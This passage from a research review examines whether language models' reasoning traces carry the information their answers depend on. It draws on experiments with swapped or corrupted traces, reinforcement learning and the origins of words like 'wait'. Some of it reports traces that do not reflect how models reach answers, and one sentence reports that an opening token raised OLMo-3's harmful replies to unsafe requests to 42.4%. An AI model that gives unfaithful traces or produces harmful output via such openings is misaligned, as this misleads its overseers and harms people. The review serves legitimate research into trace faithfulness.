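The researchers also trained models on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. The models solved 64.7% of the test mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half swapped, and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. Models trained on only correct or only swapped traces were more accurate than these, and the one with only swapped traces did at least as well as the one with only correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this dip as a sign that performance depends on the consistency of traces rather than their correctness.

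The dip suggests another explanation, which fits at least as well: the models trained on correct traces were using the traces' content, and the models trained on swapped traces had learned to do without it. Swapped and correct traces have exactly the same form, so mixing them makes only the traces' relation to the maze inconsistent. A model that ignored its traces should not do worse when trained on the mixture. But a model that had begun to read the path off the trace would get wrong paths from the swapped examples, and would have to learn a second method or work out which kind of trace it was producing.

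### Reinforcement learning on the maze models

To see how outcome-based reinforcement learning affects validity in practice, the group used it to further train each of its models on 10,000 new mazes.

For the model trained on Wilson mazes with correct traces, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct answers still followed valid traces. The model trained on the same mazes with swapped traces improved from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever producing a valid trace. The model trained on correct traces from mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the other kinds of maze, that share fell from 85–93% to 46–52%.

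Most of the change in these percentages came from newly solved mazes, nearly all of which the model solved after an invalid trace, rather than from valid traces becoming invalid. Out of every 1,000 mazes with random walls, about 456 had a correct answer and a valid trace before reinforcement learning, and about 387 had both afterwards. Correct answers with invalid traces rose from about 106 to about 504.

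Across all the test mazes, closing a cell that was not on the open list became this model's most common mistake. The share of its traces that first went wrong this way rose from 18% to 40%. A trace that only left out the line adding the cell would fail the same check, so some of these traces may have been abbreviations that the model could still use. The checker tests whether a trace follows the rules of A*, which is stricter than testing whether it contains useful information.

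The experiment confirms the group's point that training can improve answers without improving traces. Rewarding answers left trace validity unchanged in one model and lowered it in another. It made no traces valid in the models that began with swapped traces.

### School mathematics with more steps

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the swapping test on artificial school mathematics problems and got a different result. The problems come from a generator called iGSM. Each one defines a set of linked quantities in random order, and the task is to calculate one of them. For example, a problem may define the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and the task is to calculate the number of organs in the marsh. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

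The generator determines which quantities each step should use, so a program can check a model's trace against the problem. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the shuffled versions, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest unchanged.

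| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with swapped traces wrote about the wrong problem every time but still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly. Short problems dominate that average. The model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, about 30% of those with eleven, and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the training range, it did hardly better than always answering 0, while the model with correct traces scored between 58% and 83%.

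The model that learned from answers alone did slightly better than the one with swapped traces, both on familiar problems overall and on those with exactly 15 operations. Swapped traces gave no benefit here, whereas in the mazes they raised accuracy eightfold. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the problems get harder. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but still fit the same grid, while a longer mathematics problem needs more operations that depend on one another. A model can't perform many such operations in one forward pass, and a trace about another problem gives it nowhere to write intermediate results.

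This supports part of the maze finding, because models in a second domain, with a different kind of trace, again gave many correct answers after traces unrelated to the question. It also limits the finding to problems the network can solve without help from the trace's content. The stored-state view predicts this pattern.

### What the invalid traces contained

The model trained on correct traces also produced invalid ones. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations parsed properly and contained no faulty arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Training for twice as long didn't close the gap between answer accuracy and trace validity.

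The breakdown of errors makes it much less certain that the model often found its answers through steps missing from the trace, as the 31.6% might suggest. Of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers at 23 operations, the checker could not parse 352. Another 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity happened to have the right value or lead to the right result, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In the remaining 24, the wrong value matched the correct answer by coincidence or was never used again.

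A model that followed its own text exactly would have reached the correct answer in all 377 cases. These cases are like the pen problem with two mistakes that cancel out, and they give no reason to suspect that the model reached its answer in a way the text doesn't show. There are many of them because the researchers looked only at correct answers, which leaves out the traces whose mistakes led to wrong ones. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) proposes a test that avoids this selection by scoring every trace, including those that end in wrong answers.

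The counts also suggest a close link between trace validity and answer correctness. At 23 operations, 1,626 of the 1,735 valid traces (94%) led to a correct answer, compared with 750 of the 2,361 invalid ones (32%). Someone who could run the checker would learn a lot about whether to trust an answer, but users of ordinary models have no such checker.

Shuffling the first 10% of sentences made every trace invalid but had no measurable effect on accuracy. (The small differences in the table mean little, since two runs of the same training differed by ten points at 23 operations.) The model may still have needed its traces to make sense, because the shuffled part kept the names and numbers and the rest of the trace was ordinary working. The model had to manage only the first few steps without readable sentences, and could then write down each later result. Shuffling the whole trace lowered accuracy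 well below that of the model with no trace.

Puduppully and colleagues describe the slightly shuffled traces as useful without being valid, and the swapped traces as "pure ritual". A slightly shuffled trace can fail a strict check and still store what the model needs, whereas a model can learn to produce swapped traces without needing them. Kambhampati's group often draws the same conclusion from both kinds of result, but a slightly shuffled trace would still show a reader most of the working, while a swapped one would be no help.

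The creators of iGSM noticed that their models computed only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as evidence that the models planned ahead. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces also included only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on the original traces.

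They then gave the original model the same problem texts but asked for a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps were ones needed to answer the old question. The model still avoided unnecessary steps most of the time, so the result doesn't rule out planning, but it shows that a trace can be neat largely because of the training examples.

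### Wrong facts in question answering

The maze and iGSM experiments used models trained from scratch on artificial languages. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small language models on questions in English. One passage lists Morus Hasratyan's employers and when he worked for each, and the question is who else employed him while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace classifies the question as one about what happened during a period and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace misclassifies the question and quotes an irrelevant fact. Both traces are followed by the correct answer.

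The table shows final accuracy in percent on three sets of questions. CoTemp contains questions like the one above about overlapping times, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning puzzles.

| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
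| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

These mixed results refute the idea that correct traces necessarily help, which is mainly how Bhambri and colleagues present them. But in most rows the model did about as well or better without a trace, so the experiment mostly used questions that didn't need one. Only Qwen on MARCO gained much from traces of either kind, and it did better with correct ones. The larger Llama model also did worse with incorrect traces than with correct ones, though the paper describes that model's results as consistent with the main findings.

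The incorrect traces may also have contained useful information. On CoTemp, models trained on them still quoted the right fact in 57% to 75% of cases, by the paper's own scoring. On MARCO, these models did so more often than the models trained on correct traces. If a trace with the wrong label contains the right fact, a correct answer after it is not very surprising.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces were associated with correct answers in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association and concluded that the two were independent. But failing to find an association doesn't establish independence, and models that learned to write wrong traces are a poor guide to how other models use correct ones. The paper limits its findings to question answering and the models tested. People also rated the traces, but those results bear more on how traces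 affect users than on whether answers depend on them.

### Wrong numbers and misplaced steps

Developers often use traces from a strong reasoning model to train a weaker one, a process called distillation. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which features of the traces matter for this. They took 4,618 of the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview's correct solutions to mathematics problems, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version. The Qwen model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests before this training and 66.3% after training on the undamaged traces.

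| Change to the training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Critics of humanlike labels can quote the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", with some justification, because a model can learn a good deal from examples in which most of the arithmetic is wrong. But Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean that the steps are logically consistent with one another. A step that reconsiders an earlier result must follow that result, and a second case must follow a first. Most people would count this consistency as part of what a trace means.

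The last row is the closest to the swapping experiments, since every step comes from a correct solution to some other problem. Training on these traces left the model worse than before. Models trained this way learned the style of the traces without benefiting from it. They referred to earlier steps that didn't exist and announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". In the version with shuffled steps, over 92% of responses began with a word such as "alternatively" or "wait" when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

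The result with random digits has a simpler explanation. The Qwen model could already do arithmetic, and some of the digits in the training examples were still right, so it could learn the general shape of a long solution from the examples and fill in its own numbers. When every digit was random, it presumably learned to write random numbers, and it failed almost completely. Training a model on wrong numbers doesn't show that it will write wrong numbers, or that it would do well if it did.

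The same caution applies to traces with wrong final answers, which can contain many correct steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that such traces from a stronger model could train a model better than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this both to the correct steps and to the style, which was closer to what the trained model would have written. The failed Countdown attempts that Gandhi and colleagues used had worked as training examples for a similar reason.

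Parts of a trace may nonetheless be dispensable. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed the middle of long traces and fine-tuned models on the beginnings and ends. Their 32-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2% on three tests, compared with 73.5% after training on complete traces and 71.8% after training on the ends alone. They also deleted parts of traces and had models without this training generate the answer again. Deleting the middle changed the answers less than deleting the beginning or the end.

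Hwang and colleagues suggest that the middle of a trace often contains repeated checks and detours, and that a model can use its own knowledge to fill the gap when the middle is removed. Their explanation fits Melanie Mitchell's remark that much of the text can be taken out. It also implies that the remaining text contributes to the answer, since the opening sets out the problem and the end combines the results.

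### Reinforcement learning after corrupted examples

The distillation scores above show what models learned from imitation alone, but reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai tested whether reinforcement learning can undo the effect of bad examples. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with a billion parameters, and a standard set of school word problems. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step, and inserted mistakes of these types into correct solutions. A program then carried each mistake through the rest of the solution. They varied the type of mistake, its position and the share of damaged examples to make 361 training sets, including one with no damaged examples.

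After training by imitation alone, accuracy was 43.6% with clean examples and 13.8% when every example was damaged. After outcome-based reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning barely predicted its accuracy afterwards.

Misra and colleagues then cut the examples to eight three-line traces, with incorrect sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. A model trained on these traces and then with reinforcement learning solved 69.3% of problems, compared with 60.7% when the examples were the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with reinforcement learning alone. (A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct.) They conclude that the model learns form from the examples and learns to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

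Part of that form is a marker that the scoring program required before an answer. A model that solved the problem but omitted the marker got no credit. Eight examples could teach the model to include it without affecting how the model worked out its answers. The researchers attribute the other surprise, the advantage over thousands of correct solutions, to longer training on detailed examples, which they say left the model less free to explore other methods.

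The study weakens one argument from corrupted training, since a model that starts with wrong traces may end up doing well because further training corrected them. Misra and colleagues scored only the answers, so we can't tell from their results how many of the final traces were valid. In the mazes, where the group did check, the traces of the models with swapped training never became valid. But the OLMo model had already learned from ordinary text, including a lot of sensible arithmetic, so it had better patterns to return to.

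### What corrupted training can prove

Suppose two students prepare for a test on problems like Maya's pens. One practises with correct working. The other has to copy out working from an unrelated problem before writing each answer, and so learns to do the sums in her head. If both score 80%, we know the problems can be done without relevant written working, but the first student may still be using the 48 on her page.

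A model trained on swapped traces gets no useful information from them, so it must learn about the problem from the question. A model trained on correct traces has an easier method available, which is to use what it has just written. The two models could therefore reach the same accuracy in different ways. Results from swapped training would show that ordinary traces have no influence on answers only if models never learned to use information they could manage without.

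Swapped training proves that good performance doesn't require meaningful traces. It also gives an estimate of how much of a task a network can do without relevant working, which is most of the task for the Wilson mazes and almost nothing for mathematics problems with 20 operations.

The maze results are weak evidence that the model trained on correct traces relied on them. On caves with loops, it solved none of the test mazes, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 11.7%. If both had ignored their traces and computed the path from the maze, it would be odd for the model trained on correct traces to do worse. A model that depends on a written search will fail when the search goes wrong, and the maze models often kept generating to their limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a solution. The evidence is weak because training on correct traces could also have left less of the network's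 capacity for finding paths directly.

A better test is to change a trained model's trace without changing its training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave a model traces from an earlier stage of its training. On ten problems that the model could solve unaided, the supplied trace ended in a wrong answer. The model repeated that answer on seven and recovered on three. In those seven cases, the supplied text overrode the model's ability to solve the problem. But ten problems is a very small sample, and a model could copy the last line of a trace without using the steps before it. Editing a single step and checking whether the answer changes to match gives more precise evidence.

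### From small models to frontier systems

The mazes and iGSM allow exact checks because the models are small, the traces follow a fixed grammar and the researchers know all the training data. None of this is true of a frontier model. It is first trained on human writing, in which "48" nearly always means 48. Its developers also reward it for correct answers that follow traces it wrote itself. This favors text that contributes to a correct answer, which imitating swapped traces could not do.

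In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and had already been trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* steps written out in English. After training on swapped traces, it solved 98.0% of new Wilson mazes, up from 1.3%. The group takes this as preliminary support for its earlier findings. But training on answers alone gave 99.7%, so the swapped traces did not improve accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may already have been able to solve mazes and needed only to learn the format.

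The model trained on correct traces solved 99.3% of the harder mazes with long corridors, compared with 78.2% for the model trained on answers alone and 76.6% for the one trained on swapped traces. All of its correct answers on the three kinds of maze without loops followed valid traces. In caves, it solved 53.4%, compared with 61.5% for the model trained on answers alone, and only about a third of its correct answers had valid traces. For this larger model, correct traces helped on some unfamiliar problems, while the only gain from swapped traces was a negligible one on mazes with random walls.

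Evidence from models of R1's size comes mostly from tests on models that have already been trained. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, and found that the hints affected what the models went on to produce. However, inserting a hint is a cruder intervention than changing a step in a calculation.

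The school mathematics study is the most useful guide to harder problems, although its models were small. The models that had to work without relevant traces failed as soon as the problems became long. If the same is true of larger models, their traces on long problems must contain information that the answer depends on. But the correct-trace model's working also became less reliable on those problems, and at 23 operations almost a third of its correct answers followed invalid traces. A frontier model could likewise depend heavily on a trace that contains mistakes, and a user could not locate them from a correct answer or a plausible text.

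## Where words such as "wait" and "aha" come from

DeepSeek described R1-Zero's reflection as arising spontaneously during reinforcement learning, but the model may have learned its reflective phrases earlier. One way to find out is to look at base models before any reinforcement learning.

### Reflective phrases in base models

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published its results, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several families of base models 500 problems from MATH, a large collection of competition mathematics (*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*). They reported reflective phrases from every family except Llama. The phrases differed between families, with Qwen2.5 models writing "recheck" and "rethink" and DeepSeek-Math writing "let's think again". They suspected that these preferences came from differences in pretraining data.

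*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in March, tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, which, unlike these models, was R1-Zero's actual starting point. Given 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt, it also produced reflective phrases. One response contains "Aha!" just before an attempt to apply a trigonometric identity. Another, about Pascal's triangle, contains the stage direction "awkward silence" between asterisks, followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Stage directions like this are common in informal writing online, so the model was probably imitating that style.

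These examples show that the base model could produce "aha" and "wait", but not how often it did. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their counts in both studies because it often appeared where the model wasn't reconsidering anything. For the March paper, they counted a question only if a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both found reflection in a response. A keyword search alone would wrongly count "increase k and check again" as reflection, when it is an instruction to repeat a step. Results also depend on the method. The February study lists no reflective phrases for Llama-3.1-8B, while the March paper says that Llama models often wrote "think again".

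Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model. DeepSeek counted how often "wait" appeared during training and found that it hardly appeared early on. Reinforcement learning therefore probably made the word much more common in R1-Zero without introducing it.

Researchers at Essential AI looked for reflection during pretraining. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), they tested 40 snapshots saved during the training of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They gave each snapshot a problem and some working that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait,", and let the model continue. One early snapshot of the smallest model continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Later snapshots generally pointed out mistakes and recovered from them more often.

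The company's headline figures are generous. Testing 40 snapshots on six sets of problems gave 240 combinations. Models overcame mistakes in supplied working in 231 of these and their own mistakes in 154, but a combination counted if the model succeeded on just one problem in the set. Any correct answer after misleading working also counted as reflection, even if the model never mentioned a mistake.

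The researchers also wrote the "Wait," themselves. When they left it out in a test on school word problems, later snapshots still recovered more often than earlier ones, though less often than with the word. The experiment shows that a model can learn from pretraining how to continue after "wait", but not that it would write "wait" without help.

### Behaviour that grew during training

Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen models, which may not be typical. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried ten base models from several families. It used zero-RL, DeepSeek's method for R1-Zero, which applies outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a base model. GPT-4o then labelled the responses for behaviours such as verification and backtracking.

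The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models showed these behaviours from the start and changed little. But in Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking appeared in almost no responses before training and in about half afterwards. In one response after training, the model substitutes its solution into the original expression, the solution fails, and the model continues with "let's try another possibility". Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging from scratch. They also found that verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. These results conflict with the view that reinforcement learning only uncovers reflection that base models already show, though Liu and colleagues had not tested Mistral-Small-24B.

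In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Words such as "check" and "verify" slowly became more frequent, without a sudden jump. The model never wrote "aha moment", and the researchers concluded that it probably hadn't had one.

Xie and colleagues call the model's reflective behaviours emergent because the puzzles contained no examples of them. But their main run started from a model already trained to follow instructions, and some of the behaviours had appeared by step 10 of 3,600. The model more likely learned these in earlier training than in those ten steps. It also often wrote "re-evaluate" but almost never "reevaluate", which the researchers suggest may reflect how common each spelling was in its pretraining text.

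### Tracing "wait" through training

The early studies mostly looked at reflective behaviour or a mixture of keywords. In October 2026, Kou, Hou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens as the models solved problems from MATH-500, a standard test set from the same collection. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

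Kou and colleagues found 18 zero-RL runs that started from a base model that didn't use "wait". The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them, and the median accuracy gain across all 18 was 42.9 percentage points. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective openings didn't take its place. In three runs that Kou and colleagues carried out themselves, the models almost never began a sentence with "hmm" or "hold on", and used "however" instead.

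Fine-tuning on traces had the opposite effect. Of 14 models that started from a base model without the word and learned to imitate reasoning traces, 13 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, used "but" and "perhaps" heavily instead.

The table gives some of the results. The scores are percentages on MATH-500, and the rates are occurrences of "wait" per 1,000 tokens.

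| Model | Training | Score before | Score after | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8 | 91.4 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Zero-RL | 21.4 | 75.8 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2 | 79.0 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8 | 89.5 | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
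| OLMo-3-7B | Mid-training | 0.1 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 52.3 | 84.9 | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Zero-RL | 65.8 | 76.4 | 4.95 | 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the R1-Distill model both started from Qwen2.5-32B and had similar accuracy after training. Only the R1-Distill model, which had learned from R1's traces, often wrote "wait".

Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from learning the expected format. With the prompt that Kou and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.9% before reinforcement learning and 76.0% after it. Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model by giving it only the question, though other settings also differed. The true gain in ability was therefore probably much smaller than the increase in score. The finding about "wait" doesn't depend on the size of the gain, since the trained model solves about three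 quarters of the problems without writing the word.

OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the model began to use "wait" often. The word was nearly absent after pretraining. It became about 100 times as common during mid-training, a later stage in which developers train the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text that, for OLMo-3, included reasoning traces. The model also gained much of its ability to solve MATH-500 problems in this stage, as its score rose from almost nothing to 35.7%.

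The exception among the zero-RL runs was General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in about 434,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word over 100 times as often, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe almost never wrote it. Kou and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had learned the word in pretraining but rarely used it. Qwen3's developers describe a pretraining stage with more reasoning and synthetic text, but it isn't clear whether that text included traces.

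### Correcting the simple story

Many base models almost never wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning, so the claim that "base models already had it" is wrong if it means every base model. Reinforcement learning usually didn't add the word to those models. Base models that often wrote it, such as those of OLMo-3 and MiMo, had generally trained on text that included reasoning data. A base model of 2026 may therefore have already imitated many reasoning traces before its developers fine-tune it.

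Evidence from OLMo-3 also qualifies the claim by Kambhampati's group that models imitate the hesitations in human writing. After pretraining on a huge amount of mostly human text, OLMo-3 rarely used "wait" in solutions to mathematics problems. The word became common after the model trained on traces, many of them written by other models, so OLMo-3 learned to use it more from models than from people. It is harder to trace where those earlier models learned it, because few developers publish their training data. The examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base suggest that pretraining text was one source.

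The results for Mistral-Small-24B show why the word "wait" and the behaviour of checking and backtracking need separate explanations. Zeng and colleagues found far more checking and backtracking after zero-RL, while Kou and colleagues found that the trained model still almost never wrote "wait". Both findings can be right, because a model can check its answer and backtrack without using the word. Reinforcement learning may have produced new behaviour in this model or made a rare behaviour common.

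The labels that Zeng and colleagues relied on may also be wrong. Kou and colleagues checked two other labelling models against human experts on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. By the experts' count, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. By one model's labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the other model's labels roughly agreed with the experts'. Kou and colleagues did not check GPT-4o, but their result is a reason to test its labels too.

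The evidence for "aha" consists mostly of striking examples. Isolated examples of "wait" can also mislead readers about how common it is. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reinforcement learning algorithm called DAPO and quoted a response that contained "Wait, let me double check..." Kou and colleagues tested another model trained from the same base with DAPO and found a rate of "wait" that rounds to zero. The two runs may have differed, but a quoted response can also contain a word whose overall rate is close to zero. Kou and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when they sampled from the model, which would make a rare "wait" even rarer.

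### Very large models

The 18 zero-RL runs used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3-Base is about 20 times as large as the largest of them. A very large model might behave differently. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes zero-RL on a model with a trillion parameters and calls the resulting reasoning emergent.

It also argues that larger models have much richer knowledge and hidden abilities from pretraining, which reinforcement learning can then improve. If so, reinforcement learning could more easily bring out an inherited habit, and a rise in reflective phrases would be weak evidence that a larger model had invented them. To show that it had, researchers would need to count the phrases in its base model's output and search its pretraining data.

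### Recipes that multiply or erase the word

Once a model uses "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word much more common. In OLMo-3's zero-RL run, the rate rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, and ended at about 12. In MiMo-7B, another base model that already used the word, the rate rose by about a third.

OLMo-3 also began to use the word differently during training. In the base model, 89% of occurrences were "Wait" followed by a comma. By the end of training, only 38% were, and the sentences that began with the word were about half as long. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common. Kou and colleagues compare these changes to the way frequent expressions wear down in human languages. The trained model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1," which restates a correct value without raising doubt about it.

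Zero-RL does not always make the word more common. Kou and colleagues ran their own version on the same OLMo-3 base for 400 steps, leaving out the part of the formula that keeps the model close to its starting point. The word became slightly less common, whereas at step 400 of the original run it was already 1.58 times as common as in the base. The researchers couldn't determine whether the missing part of the formula explained the difference.

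They also taught a model that didn't use "wait" to use it, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

"Wait" also disappeared almost completely when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher length limit, so the original limit was probably not the cause. It could have been, because almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit that limit and earned no reward, which would favour any change that made responses shorter. When the researchers planted "Next," in place of "Wait,", reinforcement learning removed all but about 12% of those too. For this model, "wait" was a habit that training could remove with no apparent loss of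 accuracy.

Kou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is observational. Models that differ in their use of "wait" also differ in their data and training, and the checkpoints show at which stage models began using the word but not which examples they learned it from. Editing the training data gives more direct evidence.

### Two opening tokens and the word "chicken"

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that half of OLMo-3-7B's correct answers on MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. They then started every response with the full stop and blank line (a single token) and the token "Okay", and let the base model write the rest. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version of OLMo-3 trained with zero-RL.

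To find this opening, the researchers listed 20 openings the model was already likely to produce. They tried each on 30 training problems and picked the one that made repeated attempts agree most often on an answer, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. For another model, Qwen3-14B, the chosen opening was "Alright" followed by a comma, which raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

The probability of a whole response can be split into two factors:

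p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Reinforcement learning could make a good opening more likely or improve what the model writes after it. When Wang and colleagues trained OLMo-3 themselves, the probability of the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and base models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and only slightly after that. The base model was also about as accurate as the trained one when it continued from the trained model's openings. In this case, reinforcement learning mostly taught the model which of its existing ways of responding to use.

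The first word of a response also affects whether reflective phrases appear. OLMo-3 wrote phrases about checking its work in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" but in 5% of those that began with "To". Reinforcement learning could therefore increase reflective phrases just by making "Okay" a more common first word. That may explain part of the rise in "wait" that Kou and colleagues found in OLMo-3, though their own run on the same base model shows that the rise doesn't always happen.

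"Okay" opens 83% of the model-written reasoning traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data. To test whether this pattern gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training. When responses had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Chicken", the model trained on the edited data solved 37.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. On one problem, the model trained on unedited data invented a different question about chicken nuggets, while the other solved the problem it had been given. In other contexts, the model trained on edited data still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food.

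"Okay" kept its effect in the edited model, which scored 38.3% with it, even though the edit made the model very unlikely to begin with the word unprompted. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect survived because "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training.

The researchers also tested the instruction "Think step by step" by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text and using "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. Training on the edited text raised accuracy with this new prompt from 6% to 17%, about the same as the 15% the same model scored with the original wording.

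These experiments come close to McDermott's renaming test, and the opening still helped after it was renamed. The effect of "Okay" on the model has nothing to do with the impression readers may get that someone is settling down to a problem. Even punctuation can matter. When Wang and colleagues gave OLMo-3 unsafe requests, 42.4% of responses were harmful if they began with "Okay" and a comma, but 0.2% were harmful if they began with a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay".

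But the experiments don't show that the rest of the trace is arbitrary. After "Chicken", the edited model still had to write the working, and the researchers hadn't replaced the numbers or the steps. The opening may only select a style of response, and the content of that response may still matter. The effect of an inserted word also depends on its position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised OLMo-3's accuracy from 38% to about 70%, while inserting it at the start of a later one lowered it to between 23% and 30%.

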